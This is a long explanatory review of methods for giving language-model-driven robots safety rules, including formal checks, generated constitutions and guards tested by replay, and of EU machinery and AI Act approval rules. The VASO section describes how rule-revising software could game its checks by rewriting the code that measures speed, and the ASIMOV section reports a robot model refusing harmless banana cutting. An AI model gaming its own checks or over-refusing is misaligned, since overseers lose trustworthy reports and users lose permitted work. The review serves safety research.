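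A person can check a few lasting house rules this way, but not rules that change every time someone wheels in a bed. Review works well when the rules don't change. He, Desai and colleagues (2026) found this in *SOTERIA* with software agents that do jobs such as cancelling airline reservations. A language model drafts formal rules from the company's written policy. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correcting the drafts and adding what is missing. The agents broke none of the reviewed rules in 207 tasks, while the best competing method conformed in at most 93% of cases. An airline's booking tools are the same for every customer, so one review covers thousands of tasks.

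The language model can instead write ordinary code, which more people can read than temporal logic. *Don't Do That!* (Seffo, Djuhera et al., 2025) presents STPR, in which a user describes what the robot must avoid and supplies the relevant numbers, such as a fireplace's position and the highest tolerable heat. The language model then writes a short Python function that takes a point in space and returns "true" if the robot must keep away from it. The software scatters 1,000 sample points through the forbidden region, treats them as obstacles, and passes the resulting map to a standard route-finding algorithm.

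In four simulated scenes, with ten runs each, STPR always found a permitted route or correctly reported that none existed. Without the constraints, the same algorithms failed every time, though the team had chosen journeys whose normal route broke a rule. With only 100 sample points, STPR failed in two of the four scenes, presumably because routes passed between the points. It also checks only the waypoints on a route and leaves the stretches between them to a lower-level controller. The route-finding algorithm's guarantee therefore applies to the sample points, which may not match the region the user had in mind.

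Neither approach handles motion well. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety. If a robot arm is handling a cup of water near a laptop, for example, the risk depends on how fast the arm approaches and how far it tilts the cup.

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, address this by turning judgements about objects into limits on motion. Cameras build a labelled three-dimensional map, and a language model then answers three questions about what the arm is holding:

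- Which positions relative to each nearby object are unsafe? The system has 12 spatial relations, such as "above", "under" and "around".
- Should the arm approach that object with caution?
- May the arm rotate what it is holding freely?

For the cup and the laptop, the answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation". The software converts each into a limit using a fixed procedure. For "above", it takes the laptop's measured shape, extends it upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result. It defines `h` as negative inside that surface, so the barrier condition keeps the gripper out. "Caution" makes the filter slow the gripper sooner as it nears the surface, and "constrained rotation" stops the gripper from tipping the cup. If the arm is holding a dry sponge, it may pass over the laptop. The team demonstrated the system on a real arm in a kitchen, both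 with a human operator and with a learned controller.

An assessor would probably find this easier to examine than RoboGuard, because engineers wrote every kind of limit in advance and the language model only chooses among them. But if the model doesn't classify "above" as unsafe, the filter has nothing to enforce. Even a correct limit applies to the gripper's position, not to the water. The short list of limits also restricts which hazards the system can handle. Each spatial limit concerns one object in the scene, but a rule against passing between a bed and a drip stand involves two.

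### Checking skills that a robot revises

Formal checks can also govern what a robot learns. OpenETA let a robot rewrite its skills but judged the revisions largely by whether tasks succeeded. In *VASO*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge revisions with a model checker instead. They point out that a skill can succeed in every trial and still break a safety rule in untested conditions.

The robot has global specifications, which the software may not change. One of them, `G(people_observed -> X stop)`, requires that whenever the robot observes people, it stops at the next step (`X`). Each skill adds three parts that the software may revise: a local rule, a template that guides the planner, and a labelling function, which is code that turns sensor readings and commands into the true-or-false statements that the rules use.

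VASO first checks whether the local rule is compatible with the global specifications, using the model checker to try to prove that no behaviour can satisfy them all. If the proof succeeds, the language model must write another rule. In the paper's example, a driving skill had a misplaced bracket, so its local rule required the robot to drive forward when it detected a person. The software reported the conflict, and the language model corrected the rule.

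As the paper defines it, though, this check would have missed that error. A run in which nobody ever appears satisfies both rules, so the model checker would find a compatible behaviour and approve the pair. Either the software runs a stronger check than the paper defines, or the example is imprecise. A hospital would need a stronger check that tests whether the robot can obey all its rules when a person does appear.

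Next, the planner uses the skill to write a plan, and the model checker tests it against the global and local rules. If the checker finds a violation, the software turns the counterexample into written feedback, and a language model revises the template or the labelling function. One skill made a drone climb at 1 metre per second for ten seconds, so it reached 10 metres when the rule required it to stay below that height. After one round of feedback, the revised skill made the drone climb at half the speed.

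Yang and colleagues tested VASO on a wheeled robot and a drone, with 11 specifications and 400 plans. The share of generated skills that passed the compatibility check rose from 89% to 97% after one round of feedback. The paper's headline figure is that plans from the improved skills complied with 97.2% of specifications, but other passages give 96.6% and about 95%. The best competing method, which retrained the planner's language model, reached 93.5%. On requests that the skills had not been tuned for, compliance was between 92% and 100%, and the robots completed 80% to 96% of tasks.

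The 97.2% is an average over rules, so a plan that obeys nine rules out of ten scores 90%. It measures how well the planner does before anyone filters its output. A cautious operator could run only the plans that pass every check, and those plans would be guaranteed to obey every checked rule if the labelling function were correct.

That condition matters because a language model writes the labelling function and nobody verifies it. In one example from the paper, the function computed a drone's speed from its horizontal movement alone. For a command of 0.8 metres per second north, 0.6 east and 0.5 upwards, it gave a speed of 1 metre per second, which the checker accepted even though the true speed, 1.12, was above the limit. The team says that such errors are rare and that using handwritten functions instead changed the final score by less than one percentage point.

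The drone example also weakens the claim that global specifications stay fixed. Their text doesn't change, but the software may rewrite the labelling function, the code that defines "speed". Each revision is meant to reduce reported violations, and a labelling function that underestimates speed would do that just as well as a slower drone. The software's functions differed little from handwritten ones, which suggests that this seldom happened in the tests. Even so, an assessor would have good reason to lock the labelling function along with the specifications.

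### Estimating the verdict when there is no formula

Some approved rules, such as "Do not get in the nurses' way", are hard to put into temporal logic. A language model can read a plan and judge whether it complies, but it will sometimes be wrong. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for estimating how likely the judgement is to be right.

The team began with 400 plans and 15 rules that had formulas. A language model judged whether each plan obeyed a rule and explained why, and a model checker supplied the correct answer. The team then trained a small neural network on the text of the plans and explanations. The network learned to place cases where the language model agreed with the model checker in one cluster, and cases where they disagreed in another. When a new case falls in the disagreement cluster, RepV reverses the language model's verdict.

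The paper calls a case "safe" when the two verdicts agree, even if the plan itself is dangerous. A plan to run someone over would count as safe if the language model correctly classified it as breaking the rule.

In one example, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". The case lay closer to the centre of the disagreement cluster (1.10 units) than to the centre of the other (1.25 units), so RepV reversed the verdict and gave a 97.1% probability that the plan complied. The model checker confirmed that it did. Across a driving simulator and a wheeled robot using the same commands, RepV's verdicts matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time. They matched at least 90% of the time for a legged robot and a drone, which RepV had not trained on. Each of these tests used 40 plans and five rules.

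RepV calculates the probability from a separate set of 400 calibration cases. It takes those at least as close to the cluster's centre as the new case and reports the share that belong to the cluster. This overstates the probability for borderline cases. Suppose 100 calibration cases lie within that distance and 97 belong, including all of the 80 nearest the centre. Only 17 of the outer 20 then belong, so the probability for a new case at the edge should be closer to 85% than 97%. The driving plan was almost midway between the two centres, so it may well have been such a case.

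RepV's figure, even if perfectly calibrated, is only the chance that its verdict matches the model checker's. It doesn't measure whether the formula captures the English rule or whether the robot will carry out the plan as written. The figure is also reliable only if new cases resemble the calibration set, which is least likely for a rule written for a new ward. To recalibrate, engineers would have to write formulas for a sample of the new rules, which is the work RepV is meant to save.

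## The view that robots should learn lasting rules and test them on recorded experience

The hospital robot's designers didn't foresee a visitor stepping backwards, and they hadn't approved any general rule from which the software could derive G1. Supporters of a third view would let the robot keep G1 anyway, in a form people can read, if someone first tests it against recordings of the robot's past actions.

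Their main argument is that fixed rules leave too many hazards uncovered. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *A Generalizable Approach for Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planner with Constraint Space*, tested an early version of their system on 100 synthetic tasks with electrical, fire, chemical or human hazards, such as pouring liquid near electronic devices. They varied the rules that the planner received:

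| Rules available to the planner | Safe (of 100) | Safe and completed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rules only | 47 | 46 |
| Starting rules, plus new rules written on the spot | 83 | 79 |
| New rules written on the spot only | 82 | 71 |
| Starting rules, plus one round of saved rules | 56 | 51 |
| Starting rules, plus two rounds of saved rules | 62 | 60 |

With only the starting rules, the robot was unsafe in more than half of the tasks. When a language model could also write rules for each task, the robot was safe in 83 tasks, and it did almost as well without the starting rules.

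For the last two rows, the team switched off the on-the-spot writing and let the robot use only rules saved from earlier rounds. Safety rose from 47 to 62, which is less than half of the gain from writing rules afresh. The robot also faced the same 100 tasks that had produced the saved rules, so new tasks would probably have shown a smaller benefit. (The scoring counts a call for human help as a safe success if nothing dangerous has happened yet, so some of the gains may come from the robot stopping to ask.)

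These results are stronger evidence for writing new rules than for keeping them. Sermanet and colleagues give other reasons for a written list. Models vary in their knowledge, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may have too little knowledge of safety, so a shared list sets the same standard for all of them. People can also read the list, edit it and see which entry the robot relied on when it refused an instruction. Lasting rules have another advantage over RoboGuard's scene rules because engineers have time to test them before they take effect.

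### How Constraint Space adds a rule

The 2026 version of Constraint Space, which Wu and colleagues built for robot arms working at a table, stores its rules as sentences. It handles each task in these steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the scene in words, and a small neural network uses the description and the instruction to select rules from the constraint set.
2. The planner writes a plan from the instruction, the image and the selected rules.
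3. A second vision-language model, the Safety Inspector, passes or fails the plan. If it fails the plan, it also outputs a complete list of the rules that it thinks apply, together with a corrected plan.
4. The planner tries again using the Inspector's list. After three failures, the robot calls a person.
5. Another model reviews the Inspector's correction. If the correction passes, the software saves any rule on the Inspector's list that the constraint set doesn't already contain.

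With `C(t)` for the constraint set and `Ĝ(t)` for the Inspector's list, the last step is:

```
ΔC(t)  = Ĝ(t) \ C(t)        (rules on the list that are new)
C(t+1) = C(t) ∪ ΔC(t)       (add them to the set)
```

Suppose the hospital robot worked this way and held only B1 and B2. If the Inspector's list contained B1 and "do not drive between a patient and a drip stand", the software would add the drip stand rule and keep both B1 and B2, even though B2 wasn't on the list.

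The selection step matters because the planner never receives a rule that the network leaves out. A common way of choosing is semantic retrieval, which picks the rules whose wording is closest in meaning to the task. But a rule about hot drinks resembles any instruction that mentions a cup, including an empty one. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their network on examples that people had labelled. It turns each rule into a point in a 512-dimensional space, and turns the task and scene into a flat boundary through that space. With `x` for the rule's point, and `w` and `b` for the boundary, the software selects the rule if:

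```
d = (w·x + b) / |w| > 0
```

The team trained the network on 50 scenes and tested it on 50 others. Each test scene had three tasks of differing complexity, which gave 150 queries. The network chose from 93 candidate rules. Semantic retrieval had to return the same number of rules for each query.

| Measure | Semantic retrieval | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of the applicable rules that it selected) | 24.3% | 37.5% |
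| Precision (share of the selected rules that applied) | 26.1% | 40.2% |
| Queries with exactly the right set of rules | 0% | 2.7% |

The network clearly did better than semantic retrieval, but it still missed more than 60% of the applicable rules. A hospital robot with the same recall could have G1 in its constraint set and still usually fail to apply it when a person was nearby.

The Inspector, which is meant to catch what the selector misses, did much better in its own test. Wu and colleagues tested three versions of it on 390 inspections from 30 new scenes. The best version made the right pass-or-fail decision in all but nine cases (97.7%) and supplied 98.1% of the relevant rules missing from its input. When it correctly failed a bad plan, its full correction exactly matched the expected one 67.1% of the time. An exact match is a strict standard, since a sensible correction may differ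 from the one the researchers expected.

The nine wrong decisions could be safe plans the Inspector blocked or unsafe plans it let through. Wu and colleagues don't separate the two, although only the second kind can hurt someone. The strong result for missing rules weakens the case for a stored list, because it suggests the system's safety depends mostly on the Inspector recognising each hazard from scratch.

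Approved corrections change the list, and the software also uses them to retrain the selector. It treats any rule that the selector chose and the Inspector dropped as an example of a rule that didn't apply. The published design makes no exception for rules that the robot had at release. So although the constraint set can only grow, the enforced set may shrink if the selector learns to leave out B1.

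The physical evidence is two demonstrations. In one, the arm moved a bottle out of the way before putting a ball in a brush pot, and in the other it moved a pair of scissors before putting a roll of tape on a shelf. The team says the system doesn't replace collision avoidance or formal verification.

The review in the last step also covers only the scene that produced the correction, and the reviewer is the same model that writes the plans. It might approve G1 in a corridor, where keeping away from people is sensible, without accounting for a nurse who has to reach the robot to collect a specimen.

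### Generating and amending a robot constitution

Sermanet and colleagues instead tested whole sets of rules, which they call constitutions, across many situations. The rules are written in ordinary language, and the software places them at the start of a model's instructions.

The researchers generated the rules from imagined accidents. They started with ordinary images of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a change that would make each scene dangerous, such as putting a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then wrote several possible settings for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each setting, and rules that would prevent the bad instructions. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". To assemble a constitution, the software went through a long list of these rules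 and added only those that covered something new and didn't create an ethical conflict.

The team also ran generated rules through the amendment loop that had softened Asimov's First Law. After about ten rounds, the rules tend to be general and wordy.

To compare constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some questions use the edited pictures, some come from American hospitals' injury reports, and some are ethical dilemmas. The score is the share of answers that agree with human judgements. The team tested each constitution in two modes. In the normal mode, the model used its ordinary judgement. In the adversary mode, it was told to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution, so a high score there means that the written rules lead to answers that match human judgements even when the model's own values are reversed.

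| Rule set | Normal | Adversary | Average | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% | 0 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% | 370 |
| Asimov's Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% | 1,101 |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% | 2,990 |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 33,776 |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% | 297,982 |

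The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% and the best score of 84.3% are averages of the two modes, and most of the rise came from the adversary mode. In the normal mode, which is closer to everyday use, the model did slightly worse with the 32 generated rules than with no rules, and about three percentage points better after five rounds of amendment. Even this comparison is biased toward the constitutions, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question.

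Amending rules can also make them worse. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the score of Asimov's Three Laws by more than seven points. A hospital that let software amend its rules would have to retest the whole set after each round, and couldn't assume that a process that improved one set would improve another.

The best constitution is hard to reconcile with the argument that people can read written rules, because it runs to roughly 50,000 words (at about six characters per word), the length of a short novel. A shorter set of 32 rules, drawn from science-fiction plots and amended twice, scored 82.3%. It is about 2,000 words long, which a ward manager could plausibly read.

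A human reader would catch some mistakes that don't show up in the average. Under one generated rule, the robot had to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a healthcare facility might want this rule, so they think people should edit constitutions for each site. In a live demonstration, the model refused to approve cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

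Google DeepMind has continued to use the benchmark. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a technical report on its robot models, found that constitutions improved the models' safety answers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of ASIMOV, which adds videos of injuries and images paired with operating limits for the robot. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, reports that every major model violated constraints at least 30% of the time on this version when it had to consider its body's limits, physics and an image together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so current ones may do better. *ARC* also reports that a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

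### Rules as text and rules as code

The models in the second ASIMOV test were given the limits and still broke them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *MetaAct* by comparing rules that a model reads with rules that code enforces.

All their experiments used text simulators, in which a language model reads a description and types or chooses an action. The experiments involved no cameras, moving machinery or people who could be injured. The two main simulators were ScienceWorld, which contains school-level science experiments, and WebShop, an imitation online shop. In ScienceWorld, for instance, an agent has to select the thermometer before selecting the object to measure, or the episode can end at once.

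MetaAct learns such rules from recorded failures and successes. The language model doesn't write the enforcement code. It fills in a form, which for the thermometer rule looks roughly like this:

```
type:     ordered_once
first:    select the thermometer
then:     select the object to be measured
message:  "Select the thermometer before the object."
```

This is a typed rule: the model must pick one of six types, each of which accepts only certain kinds of entry. One type sets an order, and others stop the agent from repeating an action that had no effect or returning to a place it has already visited. A fixed compiler rejects invalid combinations and turns the form into code that acts as a guard. Whenever the guard blocks an action, the model receives the message.

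Zhao and colleagues used the same failures, language model and test tasks throughout the comparison. The table shows the share of episodes with at least one violation.

| How the agent received the rule | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 70% | 40% |
| As text in its instructions | 70% | 39% |
| As a guard | 0% | 1% |

The text stated the rules correctly but had almost no effect. When a guard blocked an action and reminded the agent of the exact rule, the agent complied within two more attempts 88% of the time in WebShop but only 35% in ScienceWorld.

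The fall to 0% mainly shows that the guard's code works, because the team counted violations with the same guard that had been blocking them. The figure also covers only the rules about what to select first. In a separate ScienceWorld experiment with three repetitions, the full system still had a violation rate of 16.7%. The rise in task scores, about 10 points in ScienceWorld and 8 in WebShop, is better evidence that the rules were worth enforcing, because the guard doesn't set the scores.

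The comparison gives the hospital a reason to compile G1 into a guard and not just store it as a sentence, as Constraint Space would. A guard is also easier to test. Engineers can run it on a recording to see whether it would have blocked the recorded action, whereas they have to rerun a language model to see how a sentence affects it.

### The replay test

MetaAct uses this property to decide which rules to accept. In a replay test, the software runs a proposed guard over old recordings and notes every action that it would have blocked. It then calculates three numbers:

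```
cov = failed runs in which the guard blocks something / all failed runs
eff = useful actions that the guard blocks / all useful actions
ok  = block rate in the successful runs alone

Accept if  cov ≥ 0.30  and  eff ≤ 0.15  and  ok ≤ 0.10
```

The first threshold rejects guards that do too little, and the other two reject guards that interfere with useful actions. An action is useful if it changed what the agent observed. Useful actions come from the successful runs and from any failed run that scored well enough before it failed.

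When a guard fails the test, the language model receives examples of the useful actions the guard would have blocked and the wasted ones it would have missed, and proposes another rule, for up to three rounds. The model needs recordings of successes as well as failures. In an early WebShop trial it saw only failures, and its rule would have interfered with 61.4% of successful runs.

Zhao and colleagues checked the replay test on recordings that weren't used to choose the rules. Accepted rules had a harmful-blocking rate of 6.5%, compared with 23.1% for rejected ones. For the most severe cases, which the paper calls catastrophic, the rates were 0.2% and 10.0%. The test therefore helps identify bad rules, but it doesn't remove the risk. In another analysis, with a different pool of candidate rules, the harmful rate was 18.8% with the full test and 26.1% with no test. Dropping the `ok` threshold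 changed nothing in that analysis because there were too few successful runs for it to matter.

A typical ScienceWorld rule was also based on only two failed runs, so a guard that blocked a single action in one of them had a `cov` of 0.5. The system produced accepted rules for only 10 of the 30 kinds of ScienceWorld task. Most rejected rules would have blocked nothing in the recorded failures, usually because the model had described the problem in words but the rule's form didn't capture that problem.

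The rules that did pass compared well with handwritten ones. In WebShop, the generated and handwritten guards agreed on all 1,307 test actions. In ScienceWorld, the generated guards for rules about what to select first blocked nothing that the handwritten ones allowed, but they allowed about a fifth of the actions that the handwritten ones blocked.

The team also ran the rule-writing three times on identical recordings to measure how much the language model's rules would vary. Only 2 of 20 kinds of task received the same types of rule every time, and 12 of 20 received the same verdict from the replay test. The guards' behaviour varied less than their wording, and they agreed on 86.1% of individual decisions. An assessor would still have to approve the particular guard in use, not just the process that wrote it, because the same process can produce guards that behave differently.

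MetaAct can also learn during use. Starting with no rules, an agent with the full system broke a rule in 13% of 100 consecutive WebShop episodes, compared with 31% for an agent that learned nothing and 35% for one that stored its lessons as text.

### Ten deliveries, replayed by hand

Suppose the hospital robot has recorded ten deliveries, each with ten useful actions. It delivered the specimen every time but had to brake hard for a person in three runs. The hospital counts those three runs as failures, but their actions are still among the 100 useful ones because the runs otherwise scored well.

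An engineer tests two proposed guards by replaying recorded experience. G1 is the original rule, "keep 1.5 metres from every person". G2 is a narrower alternative, "when driving past a person, keep at least 1 metre away". At each handover, the robot drives up to a nurse and unlocks the drawer, both within 1.5 metres of her.

| Run | What happened | Hard braking | Blocked by G1 | Blocked by G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
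| 1–5 | Five ordinary handovers | no | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | Passed a porter at 1.2 m, then a handover | no | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | Left the specimen in an unattended hatch | no | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | Passed a visitor at 0.6 m and she stepped back, then a handover | yes | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | A child ran at the robot from a doorway, then a handover | yes | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | Passed a porter at 0.8 m and he turned, then a handover | yes | 3 | 1 |
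| Total | | | 21 | 2 |

The engineer then calculates the three numbers, counting `ok` action by action over the 70 actions in the successful runs:

| Measure | Threshold | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cov` | at least 0.30 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| `eff` | at most 0.15 | 21/100 = 0.21 | 2/100 = 0.02 |
| `ok` | at most 0.10 | 13/70 = 0.19 | 0/70 = 0 |

G1 fails because it would block nearly every handover, while G2 passes. The replay has found the fault in G1 that a reviewer looking only at the corridor might miss, and it did so without putting anyone at risk. The blocked handovers would go back to the language model as examples, and something like G2 is a natural next attempt. (MetaAct itself couldn't write either rule, because none of its six types deals with distance.)

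The `cov` formula counts any block in a failed run, whether or not the block would have prevented the failure. G1 has a perfect `cov`, for example, but in run 9 it blocks only the handover, after the child has already run at the robot.

The result also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. All ten specimens arrived, so if the hospital had scored the runs on delivery alone, none would have failed and `cov` would have been undefined. A replay test for protective rules therefore needs someone to label the near misses.

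Seven successful deliveries are also a small sample. A rule that would block one in ten successful deliveries has a 48% chance of blocking none of seven chosen at random. The hospital would need 29 deliveries to bring that chance below 5%. Even hundreds of ordinary deliveries might not include an evacuation, during which a robot that insists on a metre of space could obstruct a crowded corridor.

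A recording also cannot show what the robot would have done if G2 had stopped it from passing the visitor in run 8. It might have taken another route, or it might have waited in front of an emergency exit and broken B2. To find out, the hospital would need a simulator or a supervised trial. It would also have to replay G2 with the robot's other rules, because Zhao and colleagues found that guards can block much more together than alone.

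### Fixed hazards and learned responses

Sima and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the hazard rules fixed and letting the robot learn only how to respond to them.

While the robot works, its software keeps a graph of nearby objects and their states, such as a tap that is running. A hazard rule applies when the graph, alone or combined with the robot's next intended action, matches the rule's conditions. After the episode, the software checks whether the robot later made the situation safe. It saves the steps in between as an example of success or failure, and a language model uses these examples to revise the written advice for that hazard.

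The team tested this in a household simulator. With a small vision-language model as the planner, the full system raised the share of tasks completed safely from 18.4% to 48.7%. To isolate the effect of learning, they let the robot practise on 60 tasks and tested it on 90 others, where safe completion rose from 20.0% to 42.2%. Early advice made the robot turn off a tap before the cup was full, and later advice told it to wait. Because the test tasks differed from the practice tasks, this is stronger evidence of lasting learning than the saved rules in the early version of Constraint Space, although it concerns advice and not safety rules.

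Sima and colleagues also made a comparison relevant to Constraint Space's weak selection step. When they replaced exact matching with a search for rules whose wording resembled the scene, safe completion fell from 48.7% to 24.0%. They could match exactly because their rules refer to a fixed set of categories, whereas Constraint Space stores free text.

The robot also can't learn from hazards that go undetected. A vision-language model updates the graph that both triggers the rules and shows whether the robot dealt with the hazard. If that model overlooks a wet floor, no rule is triggered and the robot learns nothing from the episode. The hospital robot would likewise learn nothing from its near miss unless its designers had already written a rule that flags a person 60 centimetres away. Without that rule, an engineer would still have to write G1.

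## The view that a new safety rule is a design change that needs approval

Suppose the hospital robot has dropped G1 and kept G2, the narrower rule that passed the manufacturer's replay test. The manufacturer's software generated G2, but the assessors approved the robot with only B1 and B2 and have never seen G2.

A fourth view treats a new safety rule as a change to the design. Approval applies to a particular design, so a new rule reopens the question of whether the machine is safe, regardless of whether an engineer or the robot wrote it. The support for this view comes from legal texts and standards, not experiments. These documents establish what manufacturers must do, but they don't show that robots injure fewer people when every rule change needs approval.

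### What an approval covers

An assessor approves a robot on certain assumptions, and a new rule can make them false. Suppose the hospital robot has good sensors at the front and a poor one at the back, which the assessor accepted because the robot almost never reversed. G1 then makes the robot back away from anyone who comes within 1.5 metres. The sensor and B1 haven't changed, but the assessor's reason for accepting the sensor no longer holds. Replaying old recordings probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because the robot hardly ever reversed in them.

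*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out a procedure based on this idea, called EU type-examination. A notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess products, studies the technical documents and a specimen of the machine. If the design meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate that lasts at most five years.

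The manufacturer must then report any modification to the approved type that may affect its conformity with the safety requirements. Each such modification needs additional approval, which the notified body adds to the certificate. "May affect" is a low threshold, and a rule that changes how a robot moves around people would probably meet it. A manufacturer can use a simplified procedure to renew a certificate only if it can confirm that it has not modified the type.

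The procedure is harder to apply when the robot makes the change. A certificate covers a type, meaning the design that every copy shares, but G1 exists on one robot in one hospital. If the manufacturer has sold 200 robots, they may have 200 different constraint sets a year later. The Regulation doesn't specify whether a rule that one robot writes after sale modifies the type. One sensible reading is that the ability to write rules is part of the type, so the notified body would have to assess that ability and its limits before release.

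### Which robots need an outside assessor

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six higher-risk categories for which third-party assessment is compulsory. Two of them concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components sold separately, such as an add-on guardrail. The other covers systems built into a machine, and in that case only those systems must have third-party assessment.

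Whether the hospital robot falls into the second category depends on what G1 does. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the certified layer enforces G1, the software that writes G1 plausibly helps to ensure a safety function. If only the planner uses G1, and the assessment relies only on B1 and B2 for protection, the manufacturer can argue that the rule-writing software has no safety function. A manufacturer that keeps the certified layer fixed may therefore avoid the compulsory outside assessment.

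The Regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving". The legal text refers to the machine's behaviour, and adding rules changes how the robot behaves. A manufacturer might argue that the term doesn't apply because its language model is frozen at release and only the list of rules grows, but that would be a narrow reading.

A manufacturer that needs a notified body can choose type-examination, verification of each machine, or full quality assurance. Under full quality assurance, the notified body assesses the manufacturer's system for designing, testing and inspecting its products. This may suit robots that change often, because the notified body assesses the process that produces changes as well as the design.

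### What applies now and what comes later

In December 2026, the old Machinery Directive will still govern new machines. The main dates are these:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments to the EU's AI Act entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements start to apply to high-risk uses of AI that the Act lists directly |
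| 2 August 2028 | They start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire. The Machinery Regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably includes many of the experimental robots behind the other three views. It also excludes most household appliances, because other EU laws cover their electrical safety, so it would not normally apply to a robot vacuum's keep-out zones.

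### Requirements for self-evolving machinery

From January 2027, four of the Regulation's requirements bear directly on a robot that writes its own rules:

- Before sale, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour.
- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays inherently safe.
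- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and the control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation.

G1 could take the robot outside its movement space even though it only forbids things. To keep 1.5 metres from everyone in a busy corridor, a planner might send the robot through a service passage that the manufacturer never included in that space. The duty to keep the machine correctable means that the hospital or the manufacturer must be able to remove G1 if it turns out to be harmful.

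The last requirement appears twice, with different punctuation. One version reads "no modifications are allowed to the settings or rules generated by the machinery", which seems to protect generated rules from later changes. The other has a comma after "rules", which makes it a restriction on modifications that the machine generates, and G1 would be such a modification. Both versions cover the machine's learning phase and prohibit only changes that could lead to a hazardous situation.

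A robot may therefore write rules for itself under this law, but the manufacturer must show before sale that rules nobody has written yet could not create a hazard. The manufacturer could show this for a rule that only changes one number within a tested range, but could hardly do so for a rule that a language model can word in any way.

### Whether G1 is a substantial modification

A machine that has undergone a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which is the process of showing that it meets the legal requirements. The Machinery Regulation sets several conditions, all of which must hold:

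| Condition | Does G1 meet it? |
|---|---|
| The change is physical or digital and happens after the machine goes on the market or into service | Yes |
| The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it | Debatable: the manufacturer planned for the robot to write rules, but not this rule |
| It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk | Possibly, for example if the robot now reverses towards people it can't detect |
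| It requires new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough | Only in some cases |

("Guard" here means a physical barrier, not code.)

The last condition excludes many generated rules. G1 isn't a substantial modification if it only makes the robot slow and awkward, but it may be one if it makes the robot reverse so often that it needs a rear scanner connected to its safety controller. Requiring approval for every new safety rule is therefore stricter than this part of the law. It is closer to the type-examination procedure, where a change needs additional approval if it may affect conformity.

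Under the Regulation, a "natural or legal person" who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's obligations and must carry out the appropriate assessment, except for private users who modify their own machines. A robot is neither a natural nor a legal person. If a hospital engineer reviews G1 and presses "accept", the hospital may count as the person who modified the robot. If the robot adopts G1 by itself, the manufacturer seems the more plausible candidate, but the Regulation doesn't make this clear.

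### Changes determined in advance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a substantial modification as, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change.

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn in use does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A provider could hardly rely on "the robot may improve its safety rules", because that determines almost nothing. A statement that "the robot may set its passing distance between 0.8 and 1.5 metres" would be much more likely to qualify.

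However, a manufacturer of hospital robots can't rely directly on this exception. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply, to avoid two overlapping sets of requirements for one machine. Article 43 isn't among the articles that apply.

Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the main law empowers it to adopt. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Article 43 is again not on the list. The technical requirements do include documentation, which under the Act must describe predetermined changes.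 Machinery manufacturers might therefore have to describe their planned changes without getting the exemption that the AI Act gives such changes. The Machinery Regulation's own definition covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, which might have much the same effect as the exemption, but no one can be sure how authorities will read it.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French occupational risk organisation, says the intention is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations rather than remove them. It adds that the practical effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

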